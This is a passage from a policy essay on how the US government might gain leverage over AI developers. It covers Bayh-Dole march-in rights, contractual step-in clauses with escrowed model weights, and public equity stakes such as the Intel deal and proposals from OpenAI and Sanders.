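Anyone can ask an agency to march in. Agencies have received about a dozen such petitions and granted none, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

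In 1997, CellPro, a small medical company, brought one of the strongest cases. A court had found that its device for treating bone marrow infringed patents held by Johns Hopkins University, which were based on NIH-funded research. Regulators had approved no other device of its kind, so CellPro's lawyers argued that cancer patients would suffer if the university forced it off the market. One of those lawyers was Birch Bayh, the former senator who had co-written the Act.

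NIH refused after five months. It found that Johns Hopkins and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to sell their own device and had not tried to block CellPro's immediately. The agency was also "wary" of intervening in a market to help one company, because doing so might discourage others from investing in federally funded research. According to KEI, however, NIH did stop the university from enforcing an injunction against CellPro until regulators approved the rival device. CellPro then went bankrupt and its device disappeared. KEI blames the refusal, though losing the patent case must have contributed.

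The petitions over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, were about price. Researchers at the University of California developed it with grants from NIH and the Army. By 2016 the Japanese company Astellas was charging about $129,000 for a year's treatment in the United States, compared with $39,000 in Japan and $30,000 in Canada. The petitioners relied on the Act's definition of practical use, under which an invention's benefits must be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Another manufacturer, Biolyse, offered to supply federal programmes with a generic version at $3 a pill, about 95 per cent below what Medicare was paying.

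In June 2016, NIH refused to use its march-in right because sales were rising and there was no sign of a shortage. When the government rejected a later petition in March 2023, it added that a march-in would probably not lower the price effectively because the procedure takes so long and the patents had few years left.

The 2010 petition over Fabrazyme, a treatment for a rare genetic disease, failed for a different reason. Genzyme, the only American supplier, could not make enough of the drug, but NIH declined to march in partly because no other company was likely to win regulatory approval before Genzyme fixed its factory. Licensing the drug to another company was therefore unlikely to end the shortage sooner.

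### The unfinished argument about price

Bayh and his co-author, Robert Dole, wrote in 2002 that they had never intended the government to set prices. Campaigners answer that "reasonable terms" must include a reasonable price. Two administrations have since tried to settle the question in opposite ways. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, proposed a rule against marching in solely because of price. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) reports that NIST received more than 81,000 comments, many of them hostile, and left the provision out of the final rule.

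In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that allowed agencies to consider price under the practical-use and health grounds. The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and none of its three hypothetical cases about developing drugs discussed price as a reason to march in. GAO counted 51,762 comments for or against the draft, and about 91 per cent supported it. Many people commented more than once, and support among individual commenters was 85 per cent. All 52 university comments opposed it, mostly on the grounds that companies might stop licensing inventions that the government could later license to a competitor.

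In December 2025 NIST still had no date for a final version of the guidance. It told GAO that agencies and outside groups did not agree enough to finish it.

### The threat against Harvard

The closest any agency has come to marching in on its own initiative was in a dispute that had little to do with drug prices. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Harvard University a letter and posted it on X, writing that "Taxpayers deserve the benefit of the bargain" (IPWatchdog, *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, 2025). The letter accused Harvard of reporting inventions late, neglecting the preference for American manufacturing and failing to bring inventions into use. *March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, gives Harvard's deadline as 5 September.

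Lutnick threatened to march in and license Harvard's patents to others. He also threatened to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had failed to report on time, which a different section of the Act allows. An official valued the patents at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Trump administration threatens to take Harvard's patents*.

Commerce seems to have gone no further than the letter. GAO wrote six months later that agencies had never exercised march-in rights. Harvard disputes the accusations, and JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* objects that Commerce skipped the informal stage of the procedure. A more basic obstacle for Commerce would have been that only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and most of Harvard's federal research money came from the health agencies.

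The administration was already fighting Harvard over its handling of antisemitism on campus and had frozen the university's federal funding, so many observers saw the letter as another means of pressure. People who want agencies to use march-in rights more often also disliked it. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which campaigns for cheaper drugs, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter lacked specifics and amounted to waving "a pretty big stick". A developer offered a step-in clause today would have this letter in mind and want to know exactly when officials could invoke the clause.

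### Whether an unused right has any force

Astellas had little reason to fear march-in rights after 2016, since NIH had refused every petition it had received. But Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) lists several cases in which the patent holder made concessions before the agency had to decide.

Abbott raised the price of its HIV drug Norvir by 400 per cent in December 2003. After campaigners petitioned NIH, Abbott offered to reverse the increase for federal programmes, which covered about 70 per cent of patients on HIV drugs. NIH then rejected the petition. In 2001 the health department used the possibility of a march-in to get an open licence to stem-cell patents held by a Wisconsin foundation. Ventana, a maker of medical tests, petitioned the Energy Department in 1999 for access to a patented genetic test. Ventana got its licence in a settlement, after the department had spent 30 months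 gathering facts.

These cases suggest that the right has worked as leverage, though KEI has an interest in showing this, and Abbott may have been responding mainly to bad publicity. Most of the examples also date from before 2007, and each further refusal to use the right has made the threat less believable. The agencies got results when they wanted something specific that the patent holder could give up without much loss. The Xtandi petitioners instead wanted to cut the price of a best-selling drug by more than half, and Astellas could reasonably expect that NIH would not go that far.

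The threat of government interference may also deter investors from a project, even if the government never acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from a contract clause that NIH used between 1989 and 1995.

### What a pricing clause cost NIH

NIH scientists work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which can give the company an exclusive licence to what they discover together. In 1989 NIH began including a clause that required a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price and the public investment in it. NIH never enforced the clause, but BioWorld, a trade publication, reported in 1994 that it had deterred companies from collaborating.

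Varmus removed the clause in 1995. NIH said in the announcement that the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public. Opponents of march-in rights have cited this episode ever since, because the number of agreements rose from 32 in 1995 to 153 in 1997.

KEI (2021) replied that 121 of those 153 were "materials" agreements, which did not exist before 1996 and mainly cover the supply of research materials. The other 32 were standard agreements, the same number as in 1995. Readers can check both claims against the yearly counts in NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics*.

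| Fiscal years | Type of agreement | Number signed each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1989, before the clause took full effect | All | 1, 4, 10, 20, 42 | 15 |
| 1990–1995, with the clause | All | 32, 26, 30, 41, 31, 32 | 32 |
| 1996–2001, without it | Standard | 44, 32, 43, 48, 34, 44 | 41 |
| 1996–2001, without it | Materials | 43, 121, 106, 78, 75, 76 | 83 |
| 2002–2007, without it | Standard | 34, 36, 43, 39, 22, 23 | 33 |

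KEI is right that the new type of agreement accounts for most of the jump. But it chose 1997, the weakest year for standard agreements in the first six years after the clause was removed. Standard agreements averaged 41 a year over that period, compared with 32 under the clause, so the clause might have deterred about a fifth of the agreements that companies would otherwise have signed. However, the average fell back to 33 over the next six years, even though the clause was still absent.

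The early growth is hard to interpret too, because the programme was new and might have levelled off in 1990 anyway. The clause probably deterred some companies, but the figures are compatible with no effect. They also count a minor agreement the same as one that might have led to an important drug, so they don't measure how much research the public lost. It seems that a vague clause can do harm even if nobody enforces it, and that the harm here was much smaller than the jump to 153 suggests.

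### Why march-in rights would not reach a frontier model

The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions made under federal research agreements. Land leases, building permits and loan guarantees are not research agreements, so the most valuable support that AI developers receive or might receive would not trigger the Act. Even the Defense Department's $200 million award to OpenAI in 2025 was a prototype agreement, which the Act does not automatically cover.

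If a developer used a federal grant to invent a training method and then patented it, an agency could let a competitor use the method without fear of a lawsuit. But developers protect their most valuable work by keeping it secret rather than patenting it, so the competitor would still not have the model's weights or the developer's code and training data. It would also lack the engineers who know how to make them work together.

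Tracing a model to one grant would also be almost impossible, because a frontier model draws on thousands of techniques, many of them published by other companies and universities. A similar problem arises even with drugs, which typically have only a few patents. An academic study that GAO describes looked at 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 and found just 18 for which every patent came from federally funded research. If a company holds even one patent on a drug that didn't come from such research, a march-in may not be enough to let a competitor sell it.

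A government that wants the right to step in at an AI developer has to write it into the contract for its support. Two kinds of commercial contract offer a starting point. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software often require the supplier to leave a copy of the source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier fails. Banks that finance power stations and toll roads usually reserve the right to bring in another operator if the borrower defaults.

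### Terms for a right that could work

The contract should define the asset as everything needed to run a model: the weights, the software that serves it to users, the safety filters and the operating instructions. It can leave out the training data, which the operator does not need and which may contain private or copyrighted material. The deposit should include the newest released model, and the developer should renew the deposit with each major release, since a year-old model would be worth little.

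Agencies have been reluctant to use march-in rights partly because the Act leaves so much to their judgement. The Harvard letter shows that this discretion can also tempt officials to threaten to use the rights for other purposes. More specific conditions for using them would help with both problems.

| Trigger | What must have happened | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The developer has missed a debt payment by 30 days or filed for bankruptcy, and its service has stopped or is about to | A standby operator serves public agencies and essential services for up to a year |
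| Abandonment | The developer withdraws a model that essential services use, with less than six months' notice and no adequate replacement | The standby operator runs that model and pays the developer a royalty |
| Serious safety breach | The developer ignores a written order to fix a specific danger that CAISI's examiners have found | An independent manager takes control of access to the model and can suspend it |

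A safety breach needs a different remedy from the other two. March-in rights address a shortage, such as of a drug, by bringing in more suppliers. If a model is dangerous, a second supplier would make matters worse, and a copy held elsewhere would not stop the developer from running its own. Under the remedy in the table, a manager therefore takes control of the developer's system and nobody else receives a license. For a lesser breach, clawing back some of the support would be simpler.

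Ventana's 30 months would be far too long for a model that might be out of date in six. The contract could borrow from section 1498 and let the operator start at once. An arbitrator would decide within two weeks whether the trigger was valid and set compensation afterwards. Someone other than the agency that gave the support should decide whether to step in. The Congressional Research Service raises this option for march-in rights, because officials may want to stay on good terms with companies that could later employ them. An agency that has guaranteed a developer's loan would have another reason to hesitate, since admitting that the developer is failing would expose the agency's own mistake.

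American law generally prevents a contract from taking a company's property just because the company has gone bankrupt, but it lets existing licensees keep their rights. The developer should therefore grant the licence when it signs the contract, and the trigger should control only when the operator may use it.

The hardest part of stepping in is finding a capable operator. Another frontier developer would have the skills, but it would learn a competitor's secrets. A national laboratory would be more neutral but has little experience of serving millions of users. In 2018 the British government took over the East Coast rail franchise from its private operator through a company it had ready for the purpose. The drivers and station staff transferred with the trains, so the service carried on. An AI operator would similarly need some of the failed developer's engineers, and the contract could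 set aside money to pay them for several months. The contract should also require a yearly rehearsal in which the operator starts the model from the deposited copy and checks that its results match the original's.

### What the right would do to investors

The figures below are assumptions for the same developer as before, with the same 15 per cent chance of defaulting on its $20 billion loan over ten years.

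| Cost to the developer | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, rehearsals and staff | $15 million for the custodian and operator; 10 people at $1 million each | $25 million |
| Lower sale price in a bankruptcy | 1.5 per cent chance of default; the licence takes $2 billion off what buyers would pay | $30 million |
| Misuse by officials | 0.5 per cent chance of losing $10 billion | $50 million |
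| Theft of the extra copy | 0.2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion | $20 million |
| Total | | $125 million |

Ten years of these costs, discounted at 9 per cent, come to about $800 million, or roughly a fifth of what the loan guarantee is worth to the developer. The developer's investors and lenders would bear the $80 million a year for bankruptcy and misuse. If the developer had $40 billion of other debt, lenders could recover that $80 million a year by raising the interest rate on the debt by 0.2 of a percentage point.

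Misuse is the largest item even though the triggers are narrow. If the contract instead let officials step in whenever they thought the developer's prices were unreasonable or the public interest required it, investors might see a 3 per cent chance each year of losing $20 billion. That risk alone would cost $600 million a year, as much as the guarantee saves, so the developer would turn the offer down. The universities' objection to the NIST draft is therefore much stronger against a broad right than a narrow one.

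### Whether a second copy is worth the risk

The theft estimate in the table includes only the developer's loss. Thieves who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model wherever they liked, and nobody could get it back. If such a theft would do $100 billion of damage to the public, a 0.2 per cent annual chance of it means an expected loss of $200 million a year.

The public would get the main benefit of the copy only if the developer failed, which has a 1.5 per cent chance of happening each year. To justify the risk of theft, keeping the model running after a failure would have to be worth at least $200 million ÷ 0.015, or about $13 billion. The true threshold is probably higher, because many large American companies keep operating while they restructure in bankruptcy and so would not need the standby operator.

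Continuity is probably not worth that much while several developers sell models of similar quality. Most customers could move to a competitor within weeks, as David Sacks implied when he said others would take a failed company's place. Continuity would be worth more if several developers failed together, or if a hospital system or military network had built its software around one model and needed months to replace it.

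Splitting the encryption key would reduce the risk. The developer, the custodian and a court-appointed official could each hold a part, with any two parts enough to unlock the copy. The developer then could not block a release by refusing to cooperate, and a thief who corrupted one holder could not unlock the copy. But two holders would still have to unlock it for the yearly rehearsal, and the copy is most exposed while it is running.

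Developers already run their models in data centres belonging to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a cheaper option is to use an existing copy instead of creating a new one. The contract could name one of these hosts as the standby operator and let it keep serving essential customers from the copy already on its machines. If this added only a 0.02 per cent yearly chance of theft, the threshold would fall to about $1.3 billion, which a government that relies heavily on one model might well consider worthwhile. Google hosts and invests in Anthropic but also competes with it, so the contract should forbid a host from studying the weights or using them to train its own models.

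## Public shares in the companies' gains

If a developer borrows $20 billion under a federal guarantee and then triples in value, its shareholders keep the whole gain, even though taxpayers shared the risk. Conditions such as inspections, shared safety techniques and step-in rights bring taxpayers no money when the company succeeds. A government that wants part of the gain can ask for shares, or for payments that grow with the company's success.

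### How each instrument pays

An ordinary share gives its owner a fraction of the company's value and a vote on directors and mergers. A non-voting share carries the same financial rights without the vote. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays only if the share price rises above that price. Under profit-sharing, the company hands over part of any profit above an agreed threshold. A golden share pays nothing but gives the government a veto over specified decisions.

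The table follows a developer worth $800 billion today over five years, and ignores any shares it issues to other investors.

| Instrument | Value doubles to $1.6 trillion; profit is $40 billion a year | Value stays at $800 billion; profit is $10 billion a year | Value falls to $200 billion; no profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, voting or not, in 0.5 per cent of the company | $8 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
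| Warrant over the same 0.5 per cent at today's price | $4 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 per cent of yearly profit above $20 billion | $1 billion a year | Nothing | Nothing |
| Golden share | Veto only | Veto only | Veto only |

A warrant costs the company less than shares because it gives away only future growth. But if the borrower goes bankrupt, its warrant is worthless just when taxpayers have to pay out on the guarantee. The government therefore needs warrants from several borrowers if gains from the successful ones are to cover losses on the others.

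Although profit-sharing is easy to explain to voters, it is hard to enforce. A developer can keep its profits below the threshold for sharing for years by spending more on research or booking them in a subsidiary that the contract does not cover.

Companies usually create new shares for the government, which dilutes the existing owners. To give the government a fraction *s* of the enlarged company, a company with *N* shares must issue:

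*N* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A company with 100 shares would have to issue 5.26 more to give the public a 5 per cent stake. This would reduce an investor's 10 per cent holding to 9.5 per cent. A 50 per cent public stake would require 100 new shares.

When the government pays nothing for the shares, the existing owners lose what the government gains. Half a per cent of an $800 billion developer is worth $4 billion. The guarantee in the earlier example was worth $3.85 billion to its borrower, so a guarantee of that size would not pay for even that stake, let alone the 5 per cent that OpenAI has reportedly discussed.

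### Warrants that outlast the loan

Congress authorised $1.5 billion of loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler in the winter of 1979–80, and Chrysler used $1.2 billion of them. In return, the government received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, well above the share price at the time. Chrysler recovered and repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early. It wanted the government to give up the warrants cheaply, but the Treasury auctioned them that September, and Chrysler won with a bid of $311 million.

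In the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury used similar terms for its main bank rescue. It put $205 billion into 707 banks in return for preferred shares, which paid a 5 per cent dividend, rising to 9 per cent after five years. Banks listed on the stock market also had to give the Treasury warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 per cent of the money they received. The Treasury eventually got back about $227 billion.

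That profit is weaker evidence of a good deal than it looks. In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue for Congress, estimated that the Treasury had received securities worth about $78 for every $100 it put into the large banks it studied. A private investor would have demanded much better terms for the same risk. The Treasury made money because the banks recovered.

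The Treasury also sold some of the warrants too cheaply at first. In July 2009 the Panel found that eleven banks had bought theirs back for about two-thirds of the Panel's best estimate of their value. Later that month Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion for the warrants attached to the Treasury's $10 billion investment in it, and JPMorgan Chase, which disagreed with the Treasury about the price, let the Treasury auction its warrants. An auction is a good default for AI warrants too, because officials do not have to haggle with a company they may also regulate.

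In February 2009 Congress limited bonuses for senior staff at rescued banks to a third of their pay, even at banks that had taken the money before the rule existed. The same law made early repayment easier by no longer requiring banks to raise private capital first. Ten large banks returned $68 billion in June. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were more likely to repay early. Larger and healthier banks also repaid sooner, so the pay limits were only part of the reason. Repaying early freed a bank from the pay limits but did not cancel the warrants.

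The Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and took warrants to buy about 3.1 million shares at roughly $7.50 each. The department could exercise them only from the end of 2018, and only to the extent that Tesla still owed it money. Tesla repaid everything in May 2013, when its shares traded at nearly $90, so the warrants lapsed and the government gave up a claim worth about $250 million. The department had lost more than $500 million on the solar company Solyndra two years earlier.

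The warrants rewarded the public only if Tesla was slow to repay, so they were poorly suited to giving the public a share in the company's success. The department would say that they worked, since they were meant to encourage Tesla to repay early. A developer whose credit improves would probably repay early too, so a contract should let the warrant run for its full term even if the loan is repaid early.

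Ordinary shares leave taxpayers with more of the risk. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60 per cent of the company, and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government was trying to prevent the collapse of the car industry, so the loss does not show that the rescue was a mistake.

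### Intel swapped its conditions for shares

The Commerce Department tried profit-sharing in its chip subsidies. From 2023, a company that received more than $150 million in grants had to share part of any cash flow far above its own forecast, up to a total of 75 per cent of the grant. This gave companies a reason to forecast honestly, because a low forecast could help show that a company needed the subsidy but also made it more likely to owe money later.

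Intel got out of this arrangement in August 2025. It had received $2.2 billion in grants, and the government still owed it up to $8.9 billion. Under a new deal, the government would pay that sum in exchange for 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47, below the market price. Intel said in its press release that the profit-sharing and clawback terms on the first $2.2 billion would end, to create "permanency of capital".

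Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the securities regulator, describes what the government received:

- The Commerce Department has no seat on the board and no special right to information. It must vote with the board, except on a few matters such as a breach of the agreement or harm to Intel's relationship with the government.
- It cannot sell any shares for a year, and after that only in broad public offerings.
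- It can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business (which makes chips for other companies) falls below 51 per cent within five years.

The last term uses a warrant as a penalty. If Intel's shares trade at $100 when it gives up control of the foundry business, the government can buy at $20 and make about $19 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Unlike a fixed fine, the penalty grows with the company's value. The government could hold a similar warrant for shares in an AI developer, which it could exercise only if the developer shut out government examiners.

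Intel describes the government's 433.3 million shares as a 9.9 per cent stake, apparently measured against the shares that existed before the deal. The warrant for a further 5 per cent implies a total of about 4.81 billion shares afterwards, of which the government's 433.3 million would be 9 per cent. A contract should specify the share total on which any percentage is based.

The deal has been a very good investment. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, amid a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. That would make the full stake worth more than $40 billion, whereas profit-sharing on the first $2.2 billion could have paid at most $1.65 billion.

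The Intel deal looks worse as a bargain over conduct. The agreement treats Intel's obligations under its main grant contract as discharged, as far as the law allows, so the government gave up conditions on the company's behavior in exchange for a stake in it. A government negotiating with an AI developer should expect a similar offer, because a company may well prefer a passive shareholder to oversight of its conduct.

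The administration has continued to buy stakes. Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment* reports that in May 2026 it reached letters of intent worth about $2 billion in total with nine quantum-computing companies. The page, published by a market-research vendor, doesn't name the companies or give the size of the stakes. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, so these deals are stronger evidence that the government wants the stakes than that it has obtained them. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) lists IBM and Intel as companies in which Trump had already taken a stake.

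### The proposals for AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and might pay the returns directly to citizens (described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The paper leaves open who would put in the money. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

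In a more specific proposal, quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman suggested that large companies pay an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay this tax and the fund sold none, the fund would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and about half after 28.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. According to a Reuters account of the report carried by CTV News, OpenAI wanted other American developers to give similar stakes to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other developers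 had indicated they would take part.

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake for months before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own plan in early June. Within days of that announcement, President Trump told reporters that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

Trump's cabinet had not agreed where the shares would go. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan would give families their own property, which a later government would find hard to take back. Lutnick's fund would keep the shares together, so officials could use them for other purposes, such as influencing the companies.

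Sanders's bill goes much further. Its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The companies would have 90 days to pay, and those with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. Seven commissioners, no more than four from the same party, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One commissioner would have to be an expert in AI safety. The fund could not use its money to bail out an AI company.

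The summary sets the tax at half of "all outstanding equity interests" but does not specify whether companies would issue new shares or existing owners would surrender theirs. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones, the fund would own 50 out of 150, or a third of the company. To give the fund half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5 per cent a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. AI companies pay few dividends, so the fund would have to raise most of this money by selling shares. If it began with half of each company and sold a twentieth of its holding every year, it would own about 30 per cent after ten years. The annual payments would therefore gradually reduce the lasting control that the bill also promises. The bill's summary says that the companies, not the government,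 would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the annual payment would halve if their value did.

Anthropic would start with milder measures. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 per cent, Anthropic would widen eligibility for existing capital accounts and let them hold more than index funds, possibly including shares in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise better unemployment insurance. It proposes sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only for unprecedented levels of unemployment. According to Sanders's summary, Anthropic had proposed national funds with stakes in AI. This overstates its position at the time, because Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) lists such funds among ideas that do not necessarily represent the company's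 views.

Public ownership is popular, at least in principle. In a July survey, 69 per cent of Americans backed making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). But three months later the newsletter writer Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, was still discussing the wealth fund as an idea, and no developer appears to have handed over shares since. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the plan in June, Semafor reported, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

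### A gift, a tax or a price

| Proposal | What the state would give in return | What that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's shares | $8.9 billion that it had already awarded, and release from older terms | A price |
| OpenAI's reported 5 per cent | Nothing stated | A gift |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | Nothing stated | A gift |
| Altman's 2.5 per cent a year | Nothing | A tax |
| Sanders's 50 per cent | Nothing | A tax |

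The acceptance limit applies only to a price, so Congress could set a tax far above the value of any guarantee. A tax therefore better suits people who mainly want to share the wealth from AI. It would also reach Alphabet and need not be payable in shares. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." in response to OpenAI's offer, according to Axios.

Gifts are harder to judge because the giver may expect something unwritten in return. When the 5 per cent offer became public, the White House was deciding how widely OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that the developers may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Altman's stated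 reason is that the public should share in the gains, and he had argued for a fund of this kind years before the dispute over GPT-5.6. Both motives may be real. Written terms would at least let Congress and the other developers see what OpenAI was getting for its $42.5 billion.

### Whether a shareholder state would go easy

Officials might allow the release of a dangerous model if the government owned shares in the company that made it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and that the government could raise the stake's value by helping the company grow.

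The government already has a large financial interest in developers' profits, however, because it taxes them. It takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. The 5 per cent shareholding OpenAI offered would add a claim on about 4 cents of the remaining 79, and the 50 per cent in Sanders's bill would add almost 40. On this measure, OpenAI's offer would increase the conflict of interest by about a fifth, and Sanders's bill would nearly triple it.

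The comparison probably understates the problem, because tax revenue goes into the general budget, while a shareholding has a price that anyone can look up. Trump boasted about the value of the Intel stake within days of acquiring it. If blocking a model cut the value of an $800 billion developer by a tenth in an afternoon, a 5 per cent stake would lose $4 billion. If the shares were in children's accounts, millions of parents would see the loss.

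Evidence from other industries on how governments treat companies they own is discouraging. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke pollution and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments owned these facilities outright and often ran them, so a passive 5 per cent stake might have much less effect.

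General Motors is closer to the case of an AI developer, but harder to interpret. The federal road-safety regulator considered investigating the company's faulty ignition switches in 2007 and again in 2010, and declined both times. The government owned much of GM in 2010 but none of it in 2007, so ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

Supporters of public stakes have several ways to reduce the conflict. One is non-voting shares, which would stop officials from using the government's votes to run the company. This would help with David Sacks's fear of state control, but it would do little about lenient regulation, because the government would still lose just as much money when the shares fell.

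A public fund works better if it is independent of both the companies and their regulator. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of what the fund owns. Alaska's fund holds assets all over the world. Both took money from one industry and spread it across many, whereas Sanders's fund would hold shares only in the companies that Washington most needs to supervise. Its commissioners would also have to pursue both public safety and financial solvency. A fund that sold its AI shares on a fixed schedule and bought a broad index would avoid most of these problems, but it would miss some of the gains if AI companies continued to outperform. OpenAI's paper also recommends diversified holdings.

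Equal stakes in every developer would remove the government's temptation to favour one over another. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, David Sherman of the cloud network io.net complains that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". But even with equal stakes, the government would not be neutral about a safety rule that lowered the value of all the developers, or about a start-up that threatened them. A voluntary scheme also could not ensure equal stakes if Alphabet declined to join.

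Kimball's argument about rescues seems weaker for small stakes. The government rescued Chrysler and General Motors because it feared for jobs and suppliers, though it owned no shares in either. In the earlier example, a default would cost the government $12 billion on its guarantee, three times as much as it could lose on a stake of half a per cent, so the guarantee would give it a stronger reason to rescue the company than the shares would. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $40 billion, and then the shares would matter more. Sanders's ban on using the fund for bailouts is sensible, although Congress could still find the money elsewhere.

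Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. They may have a point, because people who own part of an industry have more reason to pay attention to it. But owners also have more reason to want its share price to rise. If a government takes shares, the people who decide whether a model is safe should therefore have no role in managing those shares, and should have to publish their reasons for clearing a model that examiners had warned against.

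### Whether votes would buy safety

Sanders wants the fund to use its votes to block harmful decisions. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model, and they have no right to read its test results. A 5 per cent shareholder could at most embarrass the board. With exactly half the votes, Sanders's fund could block a resolution but would need other shareholders' support to pass one. Its stake would fall below half as soon as it began selling shares to pay its dividend.

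The developers' unusual structures weaken votes further. As of 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members own no stock can choose most of Anthropic's. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold special shares with extra votes. The bill would take equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding, so the fund would presumably get half of those special shares too. The summary does not explain what would happen to the foundation or the trust.

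A golden share can give a government a veto over particular decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share that lets the president veto plant closures and a headquarters move, among other things. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that the president would use the veto. The right worked quickly because its terms specified the decision in advance and everyone knew when the company was about to make it.

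A golden share in an AI developer might cover moving model weights abroad or closing the team that tests for dangerous behaviour. It would be less useful for releases, because an official would need the examiners' findings to know whether to veto a launch, and with those findings could act just as well under an ordinary contract. The full audit access described earlier costs about $279 million a year, while a 5 per cent voting stake costs the owners $40 billion and would not give the government access to incident logs.

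### What a stake costs

Suppose the government asks the developer with the $20 billion guarantee for a stake of 0.25 per cent. Dilution costs the existing owners $2 billion. The stake appeals to managers partly because, unlike an inspection, it takes up no staff time and delays no releases.

The stake may also make investors fear that the government will demand more later. If the stake raised the chance of a later 5 per cent levy by one percentage point a year, the owners' expected loss would be $400 million a year, or about $2.6 billion over ten years, discounted at 9 per cent. That is more than the stake itself is worth. New investors would pay less for the company's shares to make up for the risk, so raising capital would become more expensive. A clause ruling out further demands would help, but a later Congress could still impose a tax.

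Other governments may also want stakes. The Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay told Reuters that a pre-listing stake could ease investors' worries about American regulation, but he also expected other jurisdictions to demand "analogous arrangements as a condition of market access". If five governments each took 5 per cent of a developer, its other owners would be left with three-quarters of it. Even a one-in-ten chance that foreign governments would together take 1 per cent has an expected cost of $800 million. Foreign customers might also hesitate to trust a company partly owned by the American government with sensitive data. Intel, which made 76 per cent of its sales outside the United States in 2024, warned its shareholders that the government's stake could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions.

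On these assumptions, a quarter of a per cent would cost the developer about $5.4 billion. The guarantee is worth only $3.85 billion, so the developer would refuse. If the no-further-demands clause cut the added risk of a levy to a tenth of a percentage point a year, the total cost would fall to about $3.1 billion. The developer might then accept, but the remaining $750 million or so of the guarantee's value would not cover full audit access, which would cost $1.79 billion over ten years.

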